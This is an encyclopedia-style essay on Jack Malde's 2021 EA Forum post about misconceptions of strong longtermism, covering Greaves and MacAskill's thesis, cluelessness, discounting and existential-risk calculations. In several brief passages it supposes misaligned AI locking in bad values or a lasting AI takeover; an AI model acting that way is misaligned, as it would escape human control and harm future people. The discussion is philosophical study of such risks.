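# Jack Malde's "Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism"

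## The post and the thesis it defends

Strong longtermism is the thesis in moral philosophy that what matters most about our actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning everything from a century or a thousand years from now onward. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill stated it precisely and defended it at length in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. The paper's readers came largely from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

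One of them was Jack Malde, who writes as JackM on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum. In March 2021 he published *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism*, which responds to nine misunderstandings of the thesis. The post was up by 12 March, when a comment elsewhere on the forum linked to it. Malde wrote it to clear up these misunderstandings, and partly to make himself think harder about the subject. He says he isn't trying to convert anyone and thinks some objections to the thesis are sound. He claims no authority, warns that nobody else read the post before he published it, and asks readers to point out mistakes.

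The argument was already heated by then. In December 2020, Vaden Masrani had attacked the same working paper, then still a draft, in *against longtermism*. He feared that longtermism could "destroy the effective altruism movement entirely", because anyone willing to fiddle with the numbers could use its reasoning to cut off funding for any charity.

### The 2019 definition

Malde defends axiological strong longtermism (AL), the version of the thesis about which options are better or worse. It leaves open what anyone has a duty to do. Greaves and MacAskill make the claim for a "wide class" of decisions. In each of them, they hold, whichever option is best "ex ante" belongs to a "fairly small subset", made up of the options that do most for the "very long-run future", also judged ex ante.

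The "wide class of decisions" in the thesis excludes some decisions and may not include most. The paper's main example is Shivani, a philanthropist who will spend $10,000 on whatever improves the world most. Greaves and MacAskill think the same reasoning covers a graduate choosing a career or a grantmaker comparing two deworming programmes, but not someone deciding whether to click their fingers.

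"Ex ante" means judged by what one could expect at the time of choosing. In this sense, money spent on deflecting asteroids isn't wasted just because no asteroid came. The "very long-run future" begins at some surprisingly distant date, "say, 100 or even 1000 years" away. The best option overall needn't be the very best for the far future, but it must be in the "fairly small subset" of options that come near the top.

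Greaves and MacAskill concluded from this that, in evaluating actions, we can often begin by ignoring "all the effects contained in the first 100 (or even 1000) years", with short-run effects then serving as "little more than tie-breakers". This conclusion made the paper notorious, and Malde calls it a striking claim. But his own plain-language version of AL is bolder than the original in some respects. It says the far future mainly determines what we ought to do in most of our choices, or most of the important ones, whereas the original makes a claim about value, and only for a wide class of choices.

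### From a vast future to attractor states

The argument starts with the size of the future. If there is a 1% chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, roughly a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century, that chance alone adds a quadrillion (10¹⁵) expected lives, about 100,000 for every person alive today. Greaves and MacAskill consider the figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement.

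Next comes a moral premise. All consequences count equally, whenever they happen and whether or not anyone intended them. The argument needs something like this. If well-being lost 1% of its value with every year of delay, then even in an infinite future with a constant population, everything after the first century would make up only about 37% of the total. (Greaves and MacAskill put the later part at a third of the first century's amount. It comes to nearly three fifths, but the near term wins either way.)

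Put the two together and the sum looks like this. Let *t* be the length of the short run and *T* the whole span of time to come. Let ΔS and ΔL be the average difference, per unit of time, that choosing one action over another makes to expected value in the short run and in the long run. The overall difference between the two actions is then

*t* · ΔS + (*T* − *t*) · ΔL

If the short run is 100 years and the long run has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, the expected long run is 100,000 times as long as the short run. An action's long-run effect can therefore match its rival's short-run effect even if its average yearly effect is a hundred-thousandth as large.

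The case is stronger because most governments, companies and donors favour quick results. Elections, quarterly earnings and ordinary impatience push them that way. They will already have funded the best short-term projects, while good long-term projects, if there are any, remain unfunded. The argument is about where the next dollar should go, given what everyone else is doing now.

Even if the future is enormous, we may not be able to influence it predictably. The expected effects of an action might shrink so quickly over time that the short-term effects matter more. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis, and in 2019 they regarded it as the most serious objection to their view. They grant that in hindsight even crossing the road changes the distant future, since it alters who meets whom and who gets born, but Shivani needs effects she can expect in advance to be good.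 They accept that expected effects wash out for trivial decisions but deny that they do for hers, mainly because of attractor states.

An attractor state is a set of possible conditions that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters. The world might be in neither of two such states, one much better than the other, but likely to settle into one of them fairly soon. If something we do now can shift the odds, its effect will last, because persistence is part of what makes a state an attractor. Human extinction is the clearest example, and survival is also an attractor state, though a weaker one.

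Greaves and MacAskill propose several things Shivani might fund:

- **Faster progress.** If every later stage of progress arrives a year early, history swaps a year at today's level for an extra year at its final level. The gain is modest unless the final level is far above ours.
- **Lower extinction risk.** They cite an estimate that $20 billion of asteroid defence would save 8 billion expected life-years, at $2.50 each, and they suspect that work on engineered pathogens or artificial intelligence (AI) would be cheaper still.
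- **A better lasting state, given survival.** She could work against climate change, try to improve the design of a future world government or other durable institutions, or help ensure that advanced AI has goals compatible with human well-being.
- **Research or saving.** She could pay for studies of which long-term projects work, or put the money in a fund for a better opportunity later.

In one worked example, Shivani believes there is a 1% chance of a world government within a century. A billion dollars of grants would make the average life under it 0.1% better, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. Her $10,000 share is then worth 100 lives. In another example, a billion dollars cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, and her share is worth 100,000 lives. Giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would save about three lives, at an estimated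 $3,500 per life.

All those percentages are suppositions, so Masrani's complaint about numbers applies to them, though more to the world government example than to the AI one. The AI figure could be 30,000 times too high and still beat bed nets. The world government figure could be only about 35 times too high, which is a small margin when nobody knows the inputs to within a factor of ten. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the case needs only *one* course of action with a non-negligible chance of lasting influence. They also concede that long shots with high stakes don't always win on expected value and that everything depends on the numbers, so the chance has to be big enough.

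If one such option exists, AL follows by arithmetic. Suppose the best available long-run gain is at least ten times the best available short-run gain, and the option with that long-run gain does no net harm in the short run. An option with less than nine tenths of that long-run gain can't make up the difference with short-run benefits. The best option overall must therefore be among those with at least nine tenths, which are the "fairly small subset" in the definition.

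### Nine misconceptions

Malde replies to nine statements that he thinks are mistaken or at least too simple, using each as a heading. In his post, "longtermist" always means a strong longtermist, and "shorttermist" means someone who chooses actions for their near-term effects.

| Possible misconception | Malde's answer in brief | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermists have to predict the far future | Caring about far-future effects doesn't require forecasting far-future events | Malde |
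| Cluelessness (not knowing whether an action's long-run effects are good) affects longtermists more than shorttermists | Every action has long-run effects, so the problem often troubles both | Malde, drawing on Greaves |
| Longtermists have to ignore non-human animals | They shouldn't, and there may be ways to reduce animal suffering in the far future | Malde |
| Longtermists won't reduce suffering today | They may do so as a by-product, and the thesis holds only for the next dollar, given what others fund | Malde |
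| Longtermists have to give future people the same moral value as people today | Some partiality to the living may be justified, but the future is big enough to outweigh it | Malde, drawing on Andreas Mogensen |
| Longtermists must be consequentialists (who judge acts by results alone) | Theories built on duty or virtue can also support special concern for the future | Malde, drawing on Toby Ord |
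| Longtermists must be total utilitarians (who add up everyone's well-being) | Some projects raise average future well-being if humanity survives, which many other theories also count as good | The 2019 paper |
| Longtermists must be classical utilitarians (who give the worst off no extra weight) | Future people may be worse off than today's poor, and only extreme extra weight would reverse the conclusion | The 2019 paper |
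| Longtermists must embrace expected utility theory (weighing outcomes by their probability) | The conclusion survives under a few rival decision theories | The 2019 paper |

Malde acknowledges that the answers in the last three rows are "not my response". On decision theory, he defers completely to Greaves and MacAskill, though he doubts that they have dealt with the question thoroughly enough. The three answers give no independent support to a reader who already distrusts the paper.

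The list also doesn't show how widespread the errors are, so Malde is right to call them "possible" in his title. He had come across some of them and only suspected that people held the others. In his conclusion he says he believes they are "fairly common", but he quotes nobody who holds them and doesn't count how many people do.

Malde accepts two problems as real. The first is tractability. Even if attractor states exist, we may have no reliable way to steer between them. The second is fanaticism, the worry that the case for strong longtermism rests on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

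### Reception and the revised thesis

The post drew 43 comments. Two newsletters linked to it within weeks: *EA Updates for April 2021* and the March issue from Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give a share of their income to charity. Later links came from a guide to long-term planning in October 2021, an essay making a longtermist case for near-term work in July 2022, and the announcement of an introductory course on existential risk in August 2022. Forum users were still citing the post in comments in October 2024.

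A commenter whom Malde thanks as Michael had already recommended the post to a couple of people. He also suggested putting the nine headings in quotation marks, since skimmers might mistake them for Malde's own claims, and Malde did so. On 2 May 2021, Michael Aird linked to the post in *Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism"*, his notes on that paper. He thought the paper explained longtermism more precisely and clearly than anything else he had read.

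Greaves and MacAskill then published a revision of *The case for strong longtermism* on 14 June 2021, with a new definition. In "the most important decision situations facing agents today", every option that is "near-best overall" must be "near-best for the far future" and must also deliver "much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future".

Malde soon posted a summary of the changes, saying that the new definition does much the same job as the old one, more clearly. The change is bigger than that suggests. The old definition covered a wide class of decisions, while the new one covers only how a society or an individual spends money that could go to any cause, and how a person chooses a career. The thesis could therefore be true even if its claim failed for every other decision. The new definition is also stricter about the decisions it does cover. The 2019 version concerned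 only the single best option, whereas the new one requires that no option come close to the best on near-term merits alone.

The clause about larger benefits is new. Under the old wording, if one option was best for both the short run and the long run, AL was true "almost trivially", in the 2019 paper's words, even if most of that option's benefits were near-term. The new clause requires the far-future benefits to be much larger than the near-term ones.

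The revised paper drops the sentence about ignoring the first hundred years, and the mention of tie-breakers, from the passage that defines its thesis. Greaves and MacAskill instead write that, where the far-future ranking holds, a search for the best options can begin by looking at the far future alone. They now start the far future after "say, 100 years" and omit "or even 1000". They add that they don't believe near-term benefits are small in absolute terms, only that the available long-term ones are many times larger. The method is much the same but the tone is gentler. Malde's answer about present suffering, written in March, responds to wording that Greaves and MacAskill had replaced by June.

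Malde thought the most useful change was the new list of weak points. Washing out is no longer first on it. The authors now worry about their cost-effectiveness numbers, cluelessness and fanaticism. One of the two problems Malde had accepted in March stayed on the list, but the other, tractability, dropped off. He wasn't sure whether the authors had stopped believing in that objection or just ranked it lower. They seemed to him to still be strong longtermists, but perhaps less confident than before. They had also replaced the term "attractor state" with "persistent state".

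The texts still differ on how often the thesis applies. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), Greaves, MacAskill and Elliott Thornley write that the long run matters most "in many situations", which is closer to the 2019 wording. In his *Summary* of the revised paper for the institute, Thornley refers to "our actions today" without qualification. The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad edited for Oxford University Press (2025). In another chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Christian Tarsney take their rough statement of the view from a 2023 version of the paper, and it matches the one-sentence formula of June 2021 word for word.

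## Whether longtermism depends on predicting the far future

The first misconception Malde addresses is that trying to influence the far future is pointless because nobody can forecast that far. He replies that longtermists mostly need forecasts about the near future, because the world could enter the relevant attractor states soon. A nuclear war could start tomorrow, and climate change could turn catastrophic within decades. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, at one in six over the next hundred years. He forecasts no events beyond that. Longtermists only have to claim that humanity would probably never properly recover in the centuries after such a catastrophe. Malde thinks this is a weaker claim than a prediction that a particular event will happen in the distant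 future.

Malde makes an exception for speeding up progress. Its large benefits depend on people, for example, settling space or becoming capable of far greater well-being, so anyone who funds it for longtermist reasons is relying on a fairly speculative picture of the far future.

Michael Aird agreed with the main point but thought Malde had put it too strongly. He argued that longtermists still have to predict that a catastrophe or a change of course could happen in the coming years, decades or centuries, and that the world would then be stuck with the result, but that they don't need *very precise* predictions. Aird added that the case for near-term projects also depends on forecasts, but these cover shorter periods and have more precedents.

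Aird's version is better, but it still relies on a forecast about the far future that it doesn't mention. Preventing extinction this century has enormous value only if humanity then survives the centuries after it.

### The risk that never goes away

A commenter on Malde's post objected that survival isn't much of an attractor state if we can never remove some minimal risk of extinction, whether from asteroids, nuclear war or false vacuum decay (a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would destroy everything it reached). The chance that humanity still exists would then shrink exponentially over time. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, points out that a lasting risk of one in 10,000 per year leaves about one chance in 10⁴³ of surviving another million years.

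Another commenter replied that settling space would keep lowering the risk. Very distant civilisations are unlikely to die out at the same time, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one survives. Malde agreed. The argument works well for asteroids, which hit one planet at a time, but less well for vacuum decay or any other disaster that can spread between settlements.

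A further reply in the thread came from economics. In 1998 Martin Weitzman argued that someone who is unsure of the right discount rate should average the discount *factors*, the weights that each possible rate gives to a future date. For extinction risk, that weight is the chance of surviving until the date. Suppose the risk per century never changes, but we think it equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is

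S(*n*) = ½ × 0.99ⁿ + ½ × 0.9999ⁿ

The effective rate is the single constant risk that would give the same chance of survival, or 1 − S(*n*)^(1/*n*).

| Centuries | Chance of surviving that long | Effective risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.505% |
| 100 | 68% | 0.39% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 0.017% |

The effective rate starts at the average of the two risks and falls towards the lower one. If the true risk is 1%, humanity will almost certainly be gone within 1,000 centuries, so nearly all the chance of lasting longer comes from the possibility that the risk is lower. The expected future is about 5,000 centuries, compared with 197 if the average risk of 0.505% applied throughout.

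This result depends heavily on the probability we give the low risk. If that probability is 1% instead of 50%, the effective rate is still 0.47% over 1,000 centuries and 0.056% over 10,000. The calculation also doesn't support the billion-year futures in the 2019 paper, since even a risk of 0.01% per century makes surviving that long practically impossible. The paper's own calculation gave 100,000 expected centuries, about twenty times as many as this one.

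The commenter who brought up Weitzman also warned that his method is disputed. Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that averaging future values, instead of present ones, produces a rate that *rises* over time. This is a serious puzzle for interest rates but much less of one here, because if we don't know which of two risks we face, our chance of surviving is the weighted average of the two chances.

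David Thorstad, formerly of the Global Priorities Institute, later made a general argument from background risk in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that the belief that existential risk is high undermines the belief that reducing it is astronomically valuable, though many philosophers hold both. In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r*, and a catastrophe ends everything. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Reducing this century's risk alone by δ adds δ*v*/*r*. So a given reduction is worth less when the risk is higher, and eliminating this century's risk gains only *v*, the value of one more century.

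This makes Ord's one-in-six estimate awkward for Malde, who cites it to show that the danger is close. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity's expected future would be five centuries long.

The obvious reply is that the danger will pass. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, accepts that reducing one risk may achieve little while others remain, unless we are living through a "time of perils" after which the risk falls. In a follow-up a week later, he argued that a constant rate is the wrong model. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds that chance of survival much too low. Nuclear weapons threaten us for as long as they exist, but artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may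 be a danger we have to get through only once. It may also be impossible, and a benign one might protect us from all the other risks. He thought it reasonable to put the chance that something will secure our long-run survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he answered that it was just his subjective judgement.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar argument. It grants that an existential risk of only 0.001% per thousand years leaves humanity a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. But a modest chance of bringing the risk close to zero would still make the expected future enormous, so Thorstad's correction lowers longtermists' estimates of its value by a few orders of magnitude, which is too little to defeat their case.

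That is probably right if the chance of lasting safety is a few per cent. But nobody has a good way to estimate that chance. Any estimate would be a claim about the far future, and Malde's answer to the first misconception doesn't cover it.

### Whether anyone can steer

Malde accepted that tractability is a real problem. He said that to avoid an existential catastrophe, we must be able to lower the risk "not just temporarily". In Thorstad's model, much depends on that condition. Improving institutions is also difficult because someone must work out which designs are good for the distant future and then get them adopted. Malde thought research on this was still at an early stage.

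In their 2021 revision, Greaves and MacAskill estimate what three kinds of work would achieve, using three guesses at the expected number of future lives. The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100.

| Work | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
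| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Bed nets save about 0.025 lives per $100. The last column assumes ten billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, with no chance of space settlement or conscious machines. In that column, only the AI work beats bed nets, and the AI row has the least evidence behind it. Expert surveys tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 1% and 10%. Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% to be cautious, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such figures.

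Under Thorstad's formula, background risk could greatly change the AI estimate. With ten billion lives per century and the two equally likely risks from the Weitzman example, $100 saves about 50 lives. If the risk stays at one in six forever, $100 saves 0.06 lives. This is little more than twice the figure for bed nets, and the guesses behind it could easily be wrong by a larger factor.

Greaves and MacAskill can also appeal to research and saving, which could prove worthwhile even if no current project is good enough. An intractability objection would therefore have to show that nothing available now makes a difference and that almost certainly nothing ever will. That would be hard to show, though a fund or a research programme helps only if the people who use it later judge well.

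### Simple and complex cluelessness

The second misconception is that cluelessness is a reason to choose projects by their short-term effects. Malde again answers that projects chosen this way have long-term effects too.

Sometimes we can safely ignore an action's far-future effects. Malde borrows an example from Phil Trammell in which a couple is choosing whether to conceive a child on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. Conceiving on Tuesday might lead to something terrible centuries later, but conceiving on Wednesday is just as likely to, so the possibilities cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

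Giving to the Against Malaria Foundation saves lives, which probably changes the size of the population, and this affects the climate, animals and economic growth. Malde thinks that these side effects very likely matter more than the deaths averted, and that we have no idea whether they are good or bad overall. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, where we have reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one option tend to be better, reasons to think the same of the other option, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

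Malde gives a good thought experiment against counting only the lives a charity saves. Imagine that an all-knowing being produces a perfect cost-benefit analysis of the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), including every effect on climate, animals and growth. It then shows you the analysis with everything blurred out except the line about malaria deaths. You know that the blurred part contains most of the value and could be negative. Malde says he would feel completely clueless about whether to donate. He thinks we are in this position with the real analysis of AMF by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, though he isn't certain that the criticism is fair.

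Commenters disputed the conception example. Aird pointed out that a child conceived a day later will be about a day younger at every later date, which very slightly delays that person's work, carbon emissions and children. A commenter others in the thread call Denise noted that an egg can be fertilised for only 12 to 24 hours, so waiting a day may mean not conceiving that month. Another commenter wondered whether hospital staff are more tired on Wednesdays than on Tuesdays, or whether a Monday rush has cleared by then. The commenter made these effects up, but studies of weekday effects in surgery exist, and it would be odd to be sure that everything cancels exactly.

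Malde offered the simpler case of choosing between two chairs. Aird replied that one chair might be closer, nearer to other people's conversation, or a little older and more likely to have splinters. A commenter quoted a 2019 note by Lok Lam Yim about one of Greaves's simple cases, helping an old lady across the road. Yim suggested that she might tell her grandchildren about it, that they might grow up more charitable, and that some might join the effective altruism movement. Aird had independently made much the same argument. He added that there is no equally plausible story in which a kind act makes witnesses crueller.

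So perfect symmetry is rare. Malde responded that simple cluelessness is a state of mind. If two chairs look the same at a glance, you have no reason to favour either, and he thought that without an idea like this, a committed consequentialist could never choose one. Aird thought the value of information explained this better. Thinking longer is itself an action with benefits and drawbacks, and it's rarely worth the time when the choice is between two chairs. He wanted to drop the two categories and ask how predictable each effect is, over what period, and how much more we could learn. He complained that talk of "cluelessness" had led many people to conclude that we can say nothing about the long-term future.

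Malde ended up unsure that the distinction mattered much, since nobody chooses a chair or has a child in order to do the most good. He had learned from Greaves that complex cluelessness exists, and that it affects choices people do make for that reason, such as where to donate.

Aird's approach works well for the chairs example but less well for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) example. Estimating the value of further research already requires some idea of how the effects balance out, and complex cluelessness is the claim that we have no such idea.

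### When long-term work backfires

Following Greaves, Malde suggested that cluelessness might even be less of a problem for longtermists. If research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend) has a large enough expected benefit, doubts about its side effects may not matter.

A commenter objected that this underrates the chance of doing harm. Others could misuse published research, and AI safety work could speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. Near-term projects usually give quicker feedback when something goes wrong, while longtermists might never learn of their mistakes. That May, in a comment on Aird's notes on the Greaves and MacAskill paper, Michael St. Jules raised a similar worry about the fallback options. Knowledge and money saved for the future can eventually reach people who would misuse them.

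Malde conceded part of this, saying he hadn't "properly considered the possibility" that alignment research has realistic downsides. He still found it harder to believe that we are as clueless about alignment as about AMF. The omission is serious because his claim that longtermists may be better off depends on those downsides being small.

Greaves and MacAskill took up cluelessness at length in 2021, dividing the objection into five:

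- **Simple cluelessness.** Unpredictable effects cancel in trivial choices, but AI safety funding has an intended effect. They think it too pessimistic to say that such work is no likelier to succeed than to backfire.
- **Unawareness.** A would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages might have spread Christianity by force, never having thought of promoting science. We may be missing something just as important. They reply that we can include a catch-all for "everything I haven't thought of" and still choose rationally on what we know.
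- **Arbitrariness.** The probabilities are partly guesswork. But to make AI safety worse than bed nets, they say, one would need something like 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% risk of catastrophe, and $1 billion removing only 0.001% of that risk. They call this combination unreasonable.
- **Imprecision.** Perhaps we should hold a whole range of probabilities instead of one. They doubt that any reasonable range includes numbers that low.
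- **Ambiguity aversion.** Some people prefer bets with known odds, which seems to favour bed nets. Thornley lists this with the other four as objections that, in the authors' view, don't undermine the argument.

The answers to arbitrariness and imprecision consider only how small the benefit might be. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, quotes the answer on imprecision and says that this kind of claim badly understates the potential for backfire. He considers AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. By his rough guesses, working on it could do anything from lowering the chance of a lasting AI takeover by two percentage points to raising it by one. He admits that he made these numbers up, since his point is that nobody can justify a narrower range. DiGiovanni ranks one option above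 another only if it does better on every reasonable estimate. Because AI control does good on some of these estimates and harm on others, he concludes that we can't say whether it is better than doing nothing.

Andreas Mogensen had used the same demanding rule in *Maximal Cluelessness*, where he concluded that no compelling decision theory both takes our uncertainty seriously and supports effective altruism's usual priorities. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) bases the problem on unawareness and rejects the catch-all answer. Under ordinary uncertainty we can describe the outcomes we are weighing, but we can't do that for outcomes we haven't thought of or have only sketched, so any value we give the catch-all is arbitrary. We also can't assume that the unknowns cancel out, because each new discovery should change our view of what else we might be missing. He concludes that impartial concern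 for everyone, everywhere and at all times, gives us no justified preference between any two actions, though other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

The argument applies to bed nets as well, so it doesn't help shorttermists who want to do the most good overall. To that extent it supports Malde's reply to the second misconception, but it also removes the advantage he thought longtermists might have.

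In June 2026, *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited essays against DiGiovanni's argument and offered up to $50,000 for a decisive one. The competition drew 76 entries. The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, did not award the prize for a decisive essay and said the winning essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, criticized the rule that an option must win on every estimate to be preferred. Under that rule, one contrary estimate among thousands turns a clear preference into none. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees, which is close to what Aird had asked for five years earlier. One judge replied that the limits of a reasonable range are so fuzzy that even the degree may be impossible to state.

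## Which moral and decision theories support it

Someone with no remaining worries about forecasting and cluelessness might still reject longtermism because of the ethics it seems to require. Five of the nine misconceptions Malde discusses are objections of this kind.

### Caring more about people alive today

Many people think we owe more to the living than to the unborn. Economists can express this with a positive rate of pure time preference, which makes a person's well-being count for less simply because it comes later. It is the δ in Frank Ramsey's formula for the discount rate:

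*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption and η measures how much we mind consumption being unequal across time. The η*g* term reflects that extra money matters less to richer people. Only δ discounts well-being itself. In their debate over climate policy, William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% a year, and Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1%, purely to allow for the risk of extinction. At 1.5%, well-being 500 years from now counts 1/1,710 as much as ours, and well-being 1,000 years from now counts about 1/3,000,000 as much.

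Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest constant discount rate would defeat their argument, but Malde thinks they can still allow some partiality to the living. He relies on Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, which defends "discounting for kinship". We may care more about our children than our grandchildren, and more about our grandchildren than their descendants. But kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. Anyone who gives people 500 years away a weight of 1/1,710 must therefore be willing to put one of their own kin before 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen finds excessive. The discount rate therefore has to fall towards zero over time.

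This works for an individual, but Mogensen is most interested in decisions the whole world makes together, such as climate policy. Humanity as a whole has no living strangers to compare its descendants with, so it could apparently discount its descendants as steeply as it liked. Mogensen replies, crediting Alex Dietz, that we might have discovered humans living on another planet, and that it is morally arbitrary that we haven't. We would owe those people some concern, so we owe our distant descendants at least as much. Mogensen thinks a descendant's weight should probably never drop below 1/500.

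A weight of 1/500 is still low enough to affect which options beat bed nets. In the 2019 examples, the value of spending $10,000 on AI safety would fall from 100,000 lives to 200, still far more than the three or so that bed nets save. The value of the world government grants would fall from 100 lives to a fifth of a life, which is less than bed nets save. So it isn't enough to say, as Malde does, that we should care about strangers "at least to some extent".

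A better reply would be that kinship gives a donor in a rich country no reason to prefer bed nets, because the donor is usually no more closely related to the children who sleep under them than to people born in a thousand years. Mogensen makes the same point about rich countries choosing between cutting emissions and helping poor countries now.

Some people think nearness in time matters in itself, regardless of who is related to whom. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people he asked would stop the first. Lloyd also cites a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which the median respondent thought saving 324 lives a century from now was as good as saving 100 this year, a discount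 of about 1.2% a year. But 64% of respondents said a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year.

Lloyd thinks a time discount is plausible only if the weight it gives the future levels off above zero. Mogensen, in a 2022 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, also defends a form of time preference and agrees that it can't shrink the far future to nothing. Malde's answer holds against both views if the numbers are large enough, but it fails against anyone who insists on a constant discount rate.

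### Duties and virtues

Malde next answers readers who reject consequentialism with arguments from Ord's *The Precipice*. In 1790 Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Ord suggests that we owe earlier generations for what they built and can repay them only by passing it on. He also compares humanity to an impatient adolescent, arguing that gambling with our whole future shows a lack of prudence, patience and self-discipline, and that giving up on it shows a lack of hope.

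These are good reasons not to wreck the world, but they don't show that effects on the far future matter *most*. Someone who hands on a better world than they inherited may have met their obligation. Burke's partnership includes the living, who have claims of their own, and a prudent person saves for old age without starving in the meantime. Malde says only that other theories may justify "a particular concern for the future". That is true, but he is defending strong longtermism, and Ord's arguments don't establish it.

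A simpler answer is that AL makes a claim only about value, so people who think morality is mostly a matter of duties can accept it, as long as they agree that some outcomes are better than others. (A few philosophers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, don't agree.)

Some non-consequentialist views count against long-term work. Suppose we can either save Alice for certain or hold a lottery that will save one of a million other people. Some views compare what each person stands to gain. Alice would gain her life, while each of the others would gain only a one-in-a-million chance of being saved, so these views imply that we should save Alice. Long-term projects are more like the lottery, since they give each of an enormous number of people a tiny chance of a large benefit.

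Greaves and MacAskill reply that views like this produce circular rankings, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They argue that betterness can't be circular, so these must be views about duty, which don't affect AL. They add that bed nets are also a kind of lottery, because it takes many hundreds of nets to save one life. By the same reasoning, these views would favour giving cash to particular poor families. The reply protects the thesis, but it won't reassure a reader who wanted to know where to send money.

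### Whether extinction is a loss

For a total utilitarian, every additional happy life makes the world better, and extinction could prevent trillions of them. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so they are not made worse off. Extinction is then bad for the people it kills, but the absence of future generations does not make it any worse.

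Malde therefore points to projects that would raise average well-being if humanity survives. But large policies change who gets born, so after a few generations a world with the policy contains different people from a world without it. Under "narrow" person-affecting views, we can't compare two such populations. Greaves and MacAskill consider these views implausible for that reason. Under "wide" views, we can match people in one population with people in the other and compare how well off they are, so a policy can count as an improvement.

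In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill based this part of the case mainly on AI. There may be a huge future population whether or not a powerful AI system locks in bad values, but our choices affect how well those people live. The argument holds even if the average future life would be bad. Preventing extinction would then do harm, but making those lives less bad would still help.

A person-affecting view excludes much of the other evidence, because most of the estimated value of asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness comes from preventing extinction. That leaves AI safety, where the numbers are the most speculative, and even there the view counts mainly the catastrophes that leave somebody alive to suffer them. The 2019 paper gives figures only for total utilitarianism. Malde is right that people who reject total utilitarianism can value long-term work, but nobody had shown that they should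 value it more than bed nets.

In March 2025, the EA Forum held a debate week on which of the two kinds of long-term work is better at the margin, reducing the chance of extinction or increasing the value of futures in which we survive.

### Priority for the worst off

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. If future people will be richer and happier than we are, this view seems to favour helping today's poorest people.

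How much priority would it take? Let *L* be the far-future benefit of a sum of money, *S* the benefit of spending the same sum on bed nets, and *w* the extra weight that benefits to today's poorest receive. Bed nets win only if

*w* > *L* / *S*

The table applies this to four of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, in lives saved.

| Project | *L* | *S* | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better world government, $10,000 (2019) | 100 | 2.9 | 35 |
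| AI safety, $10,000 (2019) | 100,000 | 2.9 | 35,000 |
| AI safety, $100, if 10¹⁴ people are to come (2021) | 100 | 0.025 | 4,000 |
| Asteroid detection, $100, if 10¹⁸ people are to come (2021) | 0.3 | 0.025 | 12 |

Suppose future people are ten times as well off as today's poorest. If the weight on a benefit is inversely proportional to the recipient's well-being, benefits to today's poorest count 10 times as much, and none of the four verdicts changes. If it is inversely proportional to the square of well-being, they count 100 times as much, and bed nets beat both the world government grants and asteroid detection. Reversing the 2019 AI estimate would take a power of about 4.5. Malde, following the paper, says the weighting "may need to be quite extreme", which is true for AI safety but not for the closer comparisons.

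Malde also replies that future people may not be better off. Climate change, misaligned AI or a repressive world government could leave them worse off than the poorest people now. Much long-term work aims to prevent this, and giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for that work. But this doesn't support every longtermist project. Faster progress, for example, is valuable mainly if later people are far better off than us.

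### Caution about risk

Malde reports that longtermism survives under two rivals to expected utility theory.

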